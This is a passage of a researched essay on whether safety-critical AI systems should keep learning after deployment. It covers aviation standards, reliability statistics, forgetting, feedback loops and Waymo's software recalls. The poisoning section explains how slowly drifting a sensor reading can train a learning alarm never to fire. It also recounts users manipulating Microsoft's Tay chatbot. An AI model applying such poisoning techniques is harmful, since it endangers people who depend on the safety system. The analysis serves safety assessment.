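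EASA described Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives that would later serve as a basis for formal rules. EASA is now preparing those rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. EASA's page for the proposal describes it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, intended to support AI first in particular areas of aviation and possibly later in others.

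The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the regulations for individual areas of aviation. EASA meant the concept paper to be a basis for its rules, so the proposal probably keeps the paper's restriction to frozen models, although neither Unmanned Airspace nor EASA's own summary mentions learning in service.

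EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This would not necessarily permit learning in service, because an approval could still require the learning to end before deployment. A developer can do all the trial and error in a simulator, freeze the result and then install it.

The FAA has taken a similar position but has not formally excluded learning in service. In its AI roadmap, first officially released in August 2024 (FAA 2024, slides), the agency describes systems that keep learning in operation as "ongoing research topics". The roadmap's section on aircraft certification covers only "learned" AI, meaning models that stay fixed in service.

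The FAA is also less optimistic than the 2016 study about existing regulations. It expects them to be adequate for learned AI, although manufacturers will need new methods to show compliance. For learning AI, it says new regulations may be necessary, perhaps requiring active monitoring or repeated certification. It is concerned that a system could learn something that is inaccurate or does not apply more generally, and become less safe than its original version.

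The FAA's view seems more realistic than the study's conclusion. Wilkinson and colleagues showed how a manufacturer might assemble evidence before the aircraft enters service. The FAA is asking who checks the system afterwards, once it has learned something nobody anticipated. A proof covering every permitted change would address both issues, but nobody has shown how to produce one under DO-178C for a network with thousands of weights.

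The FAA does not seem to expect a quick solution. *Static vs. Dynamic*, a post on an aviation blog, reports that the agency's roadmap keeps safety assurance for learning AI in a discovery phase for more than three years.

There may also be less demand for learning in service than for frozen models. The FAA found that designers were initially interested in complex algorithms and image processing. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and flight-path prediction as examples of what machine learning could do for aviation. A developer could build any of these with a model trained entirely on the ground.

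The industry standard now in preparation is also for frozen models. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing it together under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue to "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode". The committee allows only supervised offline learning, which, according to the slides, "limits risk by preventing online learning".

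The draft covers airborne software up to DAL C, the same limit as in EASA's concept paper. For ground-based air traffic software, it goes one level higher than EASA, to software assurance level 2, where level 1 is the strictest. If a safety assessment assigns a machine-learning component a stricter level than these, the manufacturer can't use the standard.

According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This works for a frozen model, whose status changes only if someone finds a fault or releases a new version. A model that learned in service could switch categories during a flight without a new release for the manufacturer to examine.

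The standard is also taking longer than the committee planned. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, which suggests a delay of about six months.

A second issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE also plans a separate report on how reinforcement learning fits the standard, with a target date of 30 June 2027. None of the documents on its list is specifically about learning in service.

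## The case for forbidding learning in service

The standards mostly exclude learning in service indirectly, and none of the documents above sets out a complete argument for doing so. The strongest argument has four premises:

1. An approval rests on evidence that the system is safe enough.
2. The evidence is about a particular behaviour.
3. Learning changes that behaviour.
4. Nobody has checked the changed behaviour before people depend on it.

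If all four are true, people are relying on behaviour that no evidence supports, even though an assessor once approved the system. The changed system may well be safer than the original, but nobody knows whether it is.

The argument supports a ban only if people shouldn't rely on a system that learns in service, and whether they should depends on the harm it could do. Few people would demand test evidence for each new version of a program that learns which maintenance reports staff read, but people might if the program controlled when a valve on a pressure vessel closed.

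### Where the other views disagree

Few people reject the first premise outright, but people disagree about when the evidence has to exist. Developers who update continually and monitor the results accept evidence gathered after release.

Others would gather evidence about the learning method instead of each version it produces. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a method's good record can justify. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They were writing about software development methods, but the formula can also be applied to a learning rule. After 100 good updates in a row, the chance that the next one is bad is 1 in 102, or about 1%, which is far too high for a safety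 function that updates itself every day.

The second premise follows from how engineers define reliability. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a neural network's chance of failing on a random input as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. This figure applies to one network in one kind of use, and a network with different weights will get different inputs wrong.

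Engineers who would allow learning within enforced limits reply that evidence can cover a whole range of behaviours, as the algebra did for the pitch controller. The evidence can also be about a separate guard that overrides the learner. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because if they are right, nobody needs to check each change.

The third premise is true almost by definition, but some changes are too small to matter. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can rely on continuity in many physical systems, where a little more stress does a little more damage, but not in software. Neural networks fall in between. A tiny change in the weights usually changes the output only slightly, but if the output was close to a threshold, the decision can flip from "stop" to "go". How much of the old evidence still applies after such a change is a separate question.

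A developer can make the fourth premise false by checking each change first. Freeze-and-release and change plans that a regulator has approved in advance both do this. A developer can also build a check into the learning system. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, built a prototype for the US Navy, which wants software that tracks activity on the decks of its ships. The program keeps two sets of weights, one active and one in reserve. New weights replace the reserve set only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the existing ones don't, or if they perform better and the operator has chosen to maximise performance. The operator can also require a supervisor's approval. A monitor uses a stored set of test images to check that the network hasn't forgotten its earlier training.

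This check is useful but incomplete. The stored images show whether the network can still do what it did before, but the purpose of the learning was to handle new images. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't measure its accuracy on these live images, because nobody has labelled them, so it relies on indirect signs such as the network's confidence.

### How much testing one version gets

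If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). That chance is about 5% when r is 3/T. So after T hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T.

To show a failure rate below one in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour), an engineer needs about 3 million failure-free hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 units running round the clock collects 24,000 hours a day, so it can reach 3 million hours in 125 days if all the units run the same frozen version.

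The table shows what happens if the fleet changes more often, assuming that no unit fails and that evidence about one version does not count towards the next.

| How the 1,000 units change | Hours on one version | 95% upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen for a year | 8.76 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All receive a new version every 30 days | 720,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All receive a new version every day | 24,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
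| Each unit learns separately every day | 24 | 0.125 |

Even at SIL 1, IEC 61508 requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a continuously operating safety function. With daily updates, the upper bound on the failure rate is more than ten times too high. If each unit learns separately, the evidence can't even rule out one failure every eight hours. The units may fail less often than that, but one day of operation is too little evidence to show it. The evidence also arrives too late, because a new version replaces each one after 24 hours.

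Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion of a program and sees it run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without a failure. They also point out that a programmer's attempt to fix a fault can make the program less reliable by any amount. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix, and a system that learns every day changes again before it can do this.

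The 3/T rule may even be too lenient for a learning system. Ladkin and Littlewood require the chance of failure to stay constant and the program to be effectively stateless. A program may store a series of temperatures to calculate how fast a vessel is heating, but it must then start afresh, which a system that learns in service does not do.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that if software that doesn't change had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years before engineers could expect to see a single failure. They note that a changing failure rate needs even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

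That pessimism can also be used against the argument for exclusion. If testing can't establish the reliability of frozen flight software, it seems unfair to reject a learning system for the same reason. Ladkin and Littlewood add that IEC 61508 recommends development methods but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's failure rate, and they know of very few cases where someone has done so adequately.

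An assessor can test conventional software and also trace its code to the requirements, but has to rely more on testing when the weights are learned. If the network is frozen, its operating hours after release at least add to the evidence from testing.

A better reply relies on simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. A developer might therefore run millions of simulated hours on each new version overnight.

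They warned that the main doubt would then be whether the simulator and its expected answers were right. This is a particular problem for learning in service, because if a unit has adapted to something the developer didn't anticipate, the simulator probably doesn't include it either.

### How learning forgets

Learning in service can go wrong in several known ways. Offline retraining can go wrong in all the same ways, but the developer has a chance to notice before anyone depends on the result.

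Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network learns something new and loses an ability it had. Suppose an alarm multiplies each of two sensor signals by a weight, adds the results, and sounds if the total exceeds 1.8. Both weights start at 1. In an emergency both signals are 1, so the total is 2 and the alarm sounds.

For the next month, only the first sensor signals 1, and the correct total for this harmless condition is 0.5. Learning lowers the first weight to 0.5. The second weight stays at 1 because its sensor's signal is zero, so it has no effect on the error. When an emergency comes, the total is only 1.5 and the alarm does not sound. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would have handled both conditions, but the month's data contained no emergency to raise the second weight.

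Language models can also forget what they have learned when they are trained on new text. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze different parts of existing models during such training to find where the forgetting occurred. It was concentrated in the output weights for tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely appeared in the new text. The researchers then changed one training setting for the output layer and tested the change in eight setups, with models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the seven setups where training was stable, the change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting.

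Even in the best of those cases, about a third of the forgetting remained. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%. The experiments were on text, but if safety systems behave the same way, they would be most likely to forget the conditions they rarely meet, which include most emergencies.

But "catastrophic" may be too strong a word for forgetting in current models. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 30 combinations of model and further training on 12 public benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and larger models tended to forget less. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Without this correction, a model that guessed at random between two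 options would seem to forget a quarter of the questions.

Their method matters for safety because an average can hide losses. If a model loses 50 correct answers and gains 60, its score rises, but one of the 50 could be the answer that prevents an accident. Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model has lost the knowledge, which may only have become harder to elicit. A coding model, for example, might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code. This distinction hardly helps a safety function, because the output is wrong either way.

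Forgetting was also low when developers gave a small amount of further training in reasoning to a model that already followed instructions. But a unit that learns in service may have to learn from one new example at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment closer to this case, in which researchers taught a language model single facts. Its performance on general knowledge and school mathematics collapsed when they updated all its weights, and also when they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

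A model trained with a third method, which updates only a few slots in a special memory layer, learned more of the facts and forgot much less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found that this kind of update caused little forgetting, while retraining the whole model severely reduced its mathematical reasoning. Better methods therefore seem able to reduce forgetting, but an assessor would still need evidence that a particular update had not caused it.

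### Common data and feedback loops

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate data. ISO/IEC warn that continuous learning can give too much weight to common observations and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

Suppose a robot detects the same blurred shape 1,000 times. The shape is steam 999 times and a person once. If the robot always stops, it makes 999 mistakes, and if it never stops, it makes one. A learning rule that counts all mistakes equally will train the robot to keep going.

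A developer could count hitting a person as 10,000 mistakes, and the robot would then learn to stop, but only if the data include a person. If the robot has encountered only steam, the higher penalty never applies, however large it is. A developer who trains the robot offline can stage the missing cases with a dummy.

In a feedback loop, the system affects the data it will later learn from. For example, a program might choose which pumps a maintenance team inspects. Two types of pump, A and B, both have a fault rate of 4%. In the first month the team inspects 50 of each and happens to find three faults in type A and one in type B. The program estimates the fault rates at 6% and 2%, and sends the team to inspect only type A.

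With more inspections, the estimate for type A settles near its true value of 4%. That is still higher than the 2% estimate for type B, so the team never goes back to type B. Every later inspection record is accurate, but the program has stopped the team from collecting the type B records that would correct its mistake.

ISO/IEC give the example of a camera that earns a reward whenever it detects a person. The camera can learn to follow people and so miss critical events elsewhere.

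Feedback can also arise when a system trains on its own labels. The Navy prototype labels images and adds them to its training data when it is confident in the labels. In one test, Goodman and colleagues trained a network on images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. If such a network were confident in its wrong answers, it would train itself to repeat them. In their tests, retraining extended the range of rotations the system could handle when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly.

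### Poisoning and Tay

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a system learns from. ISO/IEC distinguish attacks on the inputs of a running system from attacks that inject malicious data during training. A system that learns in service trains on the inputs it receives while running, so anyone who can manipulate those inputs can also influence what it learns.

An attacker might need access only to the sensor to defeat the pressure alarm from the first section, which never fires if the reading rises by 0.1 or less each time. The attacker could raise the reading from 50 to 100 in 500 steps, which takes just over eight minutes at one reading per second. The learned normal level would then be about 90, and the alarm would not fire for any reading below about 100. A fixed alarm would have gone off after about 100 readings.

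ISO/IEC accept that a developer can sometimes leave out protection against attacks if the only possible victims are the attackers. This exception might apply to a machine that learns separately and endangers only its owner. It no longer applies if machines in a fleet share what they learn, because an owner who poisons one machine could affect all the others.

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft meant it to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

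Tay shows how quickly hostile users can find a weakness in a system that takes its material from the public. It is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests, because some of its offensive posts repeated users' words at their request, which a frozen chatbot could also do.

### Recovering the version that failed

After an accident, investigators want to rerun the system to see what it did. With a frozen model, they can take a copy of the approved version from the manufacturer's archive. But a system that learns in service may have been in the relevant state for only a few seconds.

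Suppose the pressure vessel bursts while the alarm's learned normal level is 95, and the reading drops to zero. If the alarm keeps learning, that level falls below 5 within 300 readings, or five minutes at one reading per second. This erases the value that explains why the alarm didn't sound. A neural network could overwrite its weights in the same way, or lose them when the power fails.

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the weights after every update. Each copy of a network with 10 million four-byte weights takes 40 megabytes. Saving one every second would produce about 3.5 terabytes a day, compared with just under 1 gigabyte for a copy every hour.

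Investigators could also replay the learning from a known starting version, but they would need every input in order, the exact learning program and any random numbers it used. ISO/IEC mention recording inputs for analysis after an incident, since some are transient. Even with a full record, the replay can diverge, because computers round numbers and parallel processors may add them in a different order. These tiny differences can grow over thousands of updates.

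A practical design would probably combine hourly copies with a log of all inputs between them. The system would also stop learning as soon as it detected an accident, and keep the log where it would survive the damage.

Logging could therefore solve much of this problem, at a cost. It helps less in deciding what to do about other units. If a frozen version causes an accident, the manufacturer can look up every unit that runs it and withdraw them all. If 1,000 units have learned separately, someone has to find out which of the 1,000 versions have the same fault.

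### People and mechanical parts also change

A common reply to the argument for exclusion is that it would also rule out things that are already accepted. Pilots keep learning after they get their licences, and brake pads wear down from the first day of use, yet nobody bans either for differing from what an examiner or assessor approved.

Mechanical wear usually follows a pattern engineers understand. A brake pad gets thinner, and a mechanic can measure it and replace it before it reaches a limit. Engineers can also make a part stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such margins depend on continuity and on knowing what kind of stress causes failure, and that neither condition usually holds for software. Butler and Finelli distinguish the physical failure of hardware from design faults in software. Learning in service can introduce a new design fault, so it is more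 like redesigning the brakes during a journey than wearing them down.

This answer is weaker when the learned quantity is simple. If it is a single number that can change only slowly and within a range that engineers have proved safe, its changes are not very different from the wear on a brake pad with a minimum allowed thickness.

The comparison with people is harder to dismiss. Littlewood and Strigini themselves say that surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk in many cases. If a tired human is the realistic alternative to a learning system, it seems unreasonable to demand proof that the system will fail no more than once in a million hours.

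People learn on the job too, but with checks. Airline pilots return to the simulator for regular tests, usually fly with a second pilot, and follow procedures that limit what they may try. Examiners can leave months between tests because they know roughly how human skills fade, and a competent pilot is unlikely to forget how to land overnight. They have no comparable experience with neural networks, which can change thousands of weights in a second. A pilot's bad habit normally stays with that pilot or spreads slowly, whereas every machine in a fleet that shares updates can acquire one on the same day.

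## Freezing the model and learning from fleet data

In freeze-and-release, developers periodically retrain the model offline on data that the deployed units collect. A carmaker can learn from millions of journeys this way while the model in each car stays frozen between approved versions.

Freeze-and-release addresses the fourth premise of the argument for exclusion, because someone can check the changed behaviour before anyone depends on it. A series of recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo provides detailed evidence about whether that check is good enough in practice.

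### From a recorded clip to a new release

Suppose 3,000 cars run version 7 of a model that sometimes brakes for steam rising from a manhole. Engineers want version 8 to drive through steam but still stop for people.

The cars' cameras produce far more video than anyone could upload or label, so engineers write triggers, which are rules for when a car should save a few seconds of data. One trigger might fire when the car brakes hard and the driver presses the accelerator within two seconds, since that often means the braking was a mistake.

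In shadow mode, a car runs a candidate model alongside the active one. Both receive the same sensor data, but only the active model controls the car. When their outputs differ, the car saves a clip of the sensor data. If the models differ on one decision in 10,000, engineers can review just that one.

Shadow mode doesn't reveal cases where both models make the same mistake, and it can't show what would happen if the candidate were driving. If the candidate would have braked 40 metres before an obstacle but version 7 drove on, the car's recording doesn't show what would have happened after the braking. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator and let the candidate drive, but they have to assume how other road users would have reacted.

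A person can label a clip with the correct answer, such as steam, or a larger model can do it offline, using later frames that show the car passing through the cloud unharmed. After retraining, engineers run regression tests and compare the old and new versions case by case. Version 8 might fix 400 steam clips but fail on three clips of people in fog that version 7 got right. Engineers call these new errors negative flips.

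If the manufacturer keeps good records, an investigator can work back from a car's behaviour to the data behind it.

| Step | What to identify and record |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule that fired, the car, the time and the active model's version |
| Shadow mode | The candidate's version and both models' outputs |
| Upload | An identifier and checksum for each clip |
| Labelling | The label, who or what supplied it, and the instructions they followed |
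| Retraining | The dataset version, training program, settings, starting weights and new weights |
| Regression tests and replay | The test set and simulator versions, and every result, including negative flips |
| Approval | Who decided, on what evidence, and which known faults they accepted |
| Staged rollout | Which cars received the version, and when |
| Monitoring | Incidents and distance driven, separately for each version |
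| Rollback | The reason, the time and the version restored |

In a staged rollout, a few cars receive the new version first. Suppose version 8 has a new fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, and each car drives 20 hours a day. Thirty cars drive 4,200 hours in a week, which gives a 34% chance that the fault appears. If the manufacturer then extends the release to 300 cars, the chance in the second week is over 98%, and the fault would occur about four times on average. If all 3,000 cars had received version 8 at once, the fault would have occurred about 42 times in the first week.

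This helps only if someone recognises the fault when it occurs. The manufacturer can then roll back to version 7, which also restores the braking for steam. A rollback may not be possible if the maps or other software have since changed and no longer work with the old version.

### Tesla and Waymo

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, described a cycle like this at a computer-vision conference in June 2021. His team had written 221 triggers, including one for disagreements between the camera and the radar, and had gone through seven rounds of shadow mode. The resulting dataset had a million clips of about ten seconds each, or some 2,800 hours of driving, and took up 1.5 petabytes. Tesla's customers supply much of the signal without extra effort, because overriding the system marks a possible error.

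Waymo's cars have no driver to do this. The fleet is much smaller than Tesla's but heavily used. In May 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 US cities, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (2026). Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 driverless vehicles by November. Waymo owns them all and knows which software each one runs.

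Waymo identifies its driverless software releases by date. Its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), mentions a "normal software release cadence" but does not give the interval. Waymo took until mid-September 2025 to deploy its 20 August release broadly, so a single rollout can last several weeks.

### When a new version needs approval

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to approved types.

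Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an online copy of the EU text, defines software as "digital data and instruction", and a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including by changing configuration parameters. A file of retrained weights fits both definitions. Weights that a car changes by itself do not arrive in a package and have no version number, so the regulation's update procedure has no obvious place for learning in service.

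The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to prepare, record and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still complies. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version uniquely, confirm that the versions on a vehicle match its records, and work out which other systems an update could affect.

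An RX software identification number, or RXSWIN, links the software to its approvals. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering equipment comes under Regulation No. 79, for example, so an R79SWIN would represent all the software that matters for the steering approval. The manufacturer must change the RXSWIN if an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval.

To find out whether an update affects an approval, the manufacturer considers three things, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists:

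- whether the technical description filed with the authority needs to change;
- whether the test results no longer cover the modified vehicle;
- whether a change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval.

If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) explained in slides for the carmaker Stellantis. Otherwise, it can release the update under its certified processes. In either case, it must record the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

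The second consideration is the difficult one for a retrained network, because someone has to judge whether a braking test passed with the old weights still applies to the new ones. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, and the authority has mainly approved the process for making it.

Updating cars that are already registered raises further legal problems. In 2021, Zastrow listed the need to harmonise national laws so that manufacturers could send such cars updates that affect their approval. According to the *UN R156* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a later version of the regulation requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during such an update. Another document on the site raises the question of whether updates that affect approval are possible at all under regulations that don't refer to the RXSWIN rules.

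The UN adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case and a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, still in square brackets. UN vehicle regulations usually enter into force at least six months after notification, so manufacturers probably can't use this one before 2027.

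A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries outside the type approval system, including the United States. It combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case describes a particular system, so a manufacturer that retrains its model would presumably have to show that the case still holds. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the new rules a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

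US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo could change its software without prior federal approval. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate vehicles afterwards. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must file a recall, even if it can fix the defect with a download.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

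The features for priority vehicles already existed, and the fault appeared only when Waymo combined them with the new predictions. A test of the predictions alone might well have shown an improvement. Waymo doesn't say whether it retrained a network or rewrote code, so the case is evidence about the release process, not specifically about retraining.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the fault |
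| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles |

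Waymo began installing the fix 44 days after the first known event, and every affected car had it after 56 days. The rollout began only six days after the committee's decision and was complete 18 days after it. Most of the delay came before the decision, while engineers were still working out what was wrong.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but engineers recognised only later that it was the first of a series. Outsiders were also watching. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA cites media reports as the reason for its investigation. Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

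Since the behaviour appeared only with the August release, Waymo could in principle have rolled back to the previous one. It does not explain why it wrote a new fix instead. A rollback might have been faster, but it would have removed any improvements in the August release.

### Did the fix work?

The Austin district told Waymo on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since the company's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout continued until 17 November. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, when every affected car had the fix.

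In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, the car in the January incident stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan. The query was whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A fix to the priority-vehicle logic could not have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

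Waymo may, then, have repaired the fault it had identified, and the later incidents may have had other causes. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

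The rate of incidents may have fallen even though most of them came after the fix. The rollout ended 89 days after the August release, and NHTSA opened its query 354 days after that. If the incidents split almost evenly between the two periods, the daily rate fell by about three-quarters, although the second period also included the summer holidays. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

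Waymo had little evidence that the fix worked when its Safety Board met on 2 December. It knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. By the 3/T rule in the previous section, even two weeks without a citation after the rollout would have shown only that the rate was probably below 1.5 a week, a limit barely below the earlier rate.

Freezing the model at least let NHTSA sort incidents into those before and after the fix, because every affected car had received it by a known date. If each car had been learning separately, there would have been no such date.

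### Errors that every car shares

In the school-bus recall, Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. Human drivers pass school buses too, and Waymo's cars accounted for only 24 of the more than 7,000 citations Austin police had issued by January. But Assistant Chief Travis Pickford pointed out that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Pickford's point still shows that people and the fleet learn differently, since a person who gets a fine can change overnight but only that person changes, whereas the fleet took weeks and then changed everywhere.

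A shared error can appear in many cars at once, as happened in freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described five cars driving past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, after a single case on 11 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

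Waymo updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. This fix did not end the problem either. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November while still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

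Waymo's fastest response was to restrict where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from high-speed roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

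A staged rollout limits the damage from a shared error only if the fault appears often enough in the first cars to be noticed. A fault that occurs only with a school bus, a stopped car and a particular prediction might not appear in a small test group during August, when many schools are closed. A manufacturer could base the first stage on the situations encountered as well as the number of cars, for example by waiting until cars with the new version had encountered several hundred school buses before releasing it to more cars.

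### What the triggers miss

A trigger detects only what someone thought to look for. If a car wrongly calculates that it is allowed to pass a bus, its own records may look normal because it did what it planned. A driver's reaction can expose the mistake, but an empty robotaxi has to rely on other signals, such as a remote assistant, a complaint or a camera on the bus.

Engineers can reduce this problem by also saving clips at random. Suppose a fleet makes a million stops a month and 100 of them involve an error that no trigger detects. A random sample of 1,000 stops has only about a 10% chance of including any of those errors, while a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. A random sample of reasonable size can therefore reveal common blind spots, but it will probably miss rare ones.

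Outside reports are a useful supplement because they don't depend on the car detecting its own errors. In Austin, the bus cameras recorded the violation whether or not the car's software detected it. A manufacturer could formally include such reports in its monitoring and add a trigger for each new kind of error they reveal.

### Privacy

A car that records an unusual scene may also record people who never agreed to be filmed, such as a pedestrian or a child getting off a bus. Owners may not expect strangers to see their footage. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars among themselves.

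Triggers help with privacy because the car uploads short clips and discards the rest. The manufacturer can also blur faces and number plates and limit who sees the footage. Blurring faces can reduce safety, however, because it hides where a pedestrian is looking, and the model may need to learn from that information.

Engineers need the original training data to reproduce a version of the model, but privacy law may entitle someone to have their clip deleted. If the manufacturer kept the clip's identifier and a note of the deletion, it could account for the gap in the dataset but not repeat the training exactly.

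### When releases become almost continuous

If a manufacturer automates the whole cycle and releases a new version every night, with no time for anyone to examine the results, the process differs little from a fleet that learns together. The best interval between releases depends partly on how quickly the world changes.

The pause before release matters only if someone can use it to stop the release. A nightly update could be acceptable if it has to pass tests that have caught bad versions before and a person can reject it. A yearly update could be worse if its tests don't include the situation that has changed. In the school-bus case, Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the fix before installing it, but the violations continued.

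Frequent releases also make monitoring harder. If each rollout takes two weeks and a new one starts every week, the fleet always contains at least two versions, and engineers must count incidents and driving hours separately for each. Each version also collects fewer hours, which leaves too little evidence to assess it, as with a fleet that learns every day.

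## Approving future changes in advance

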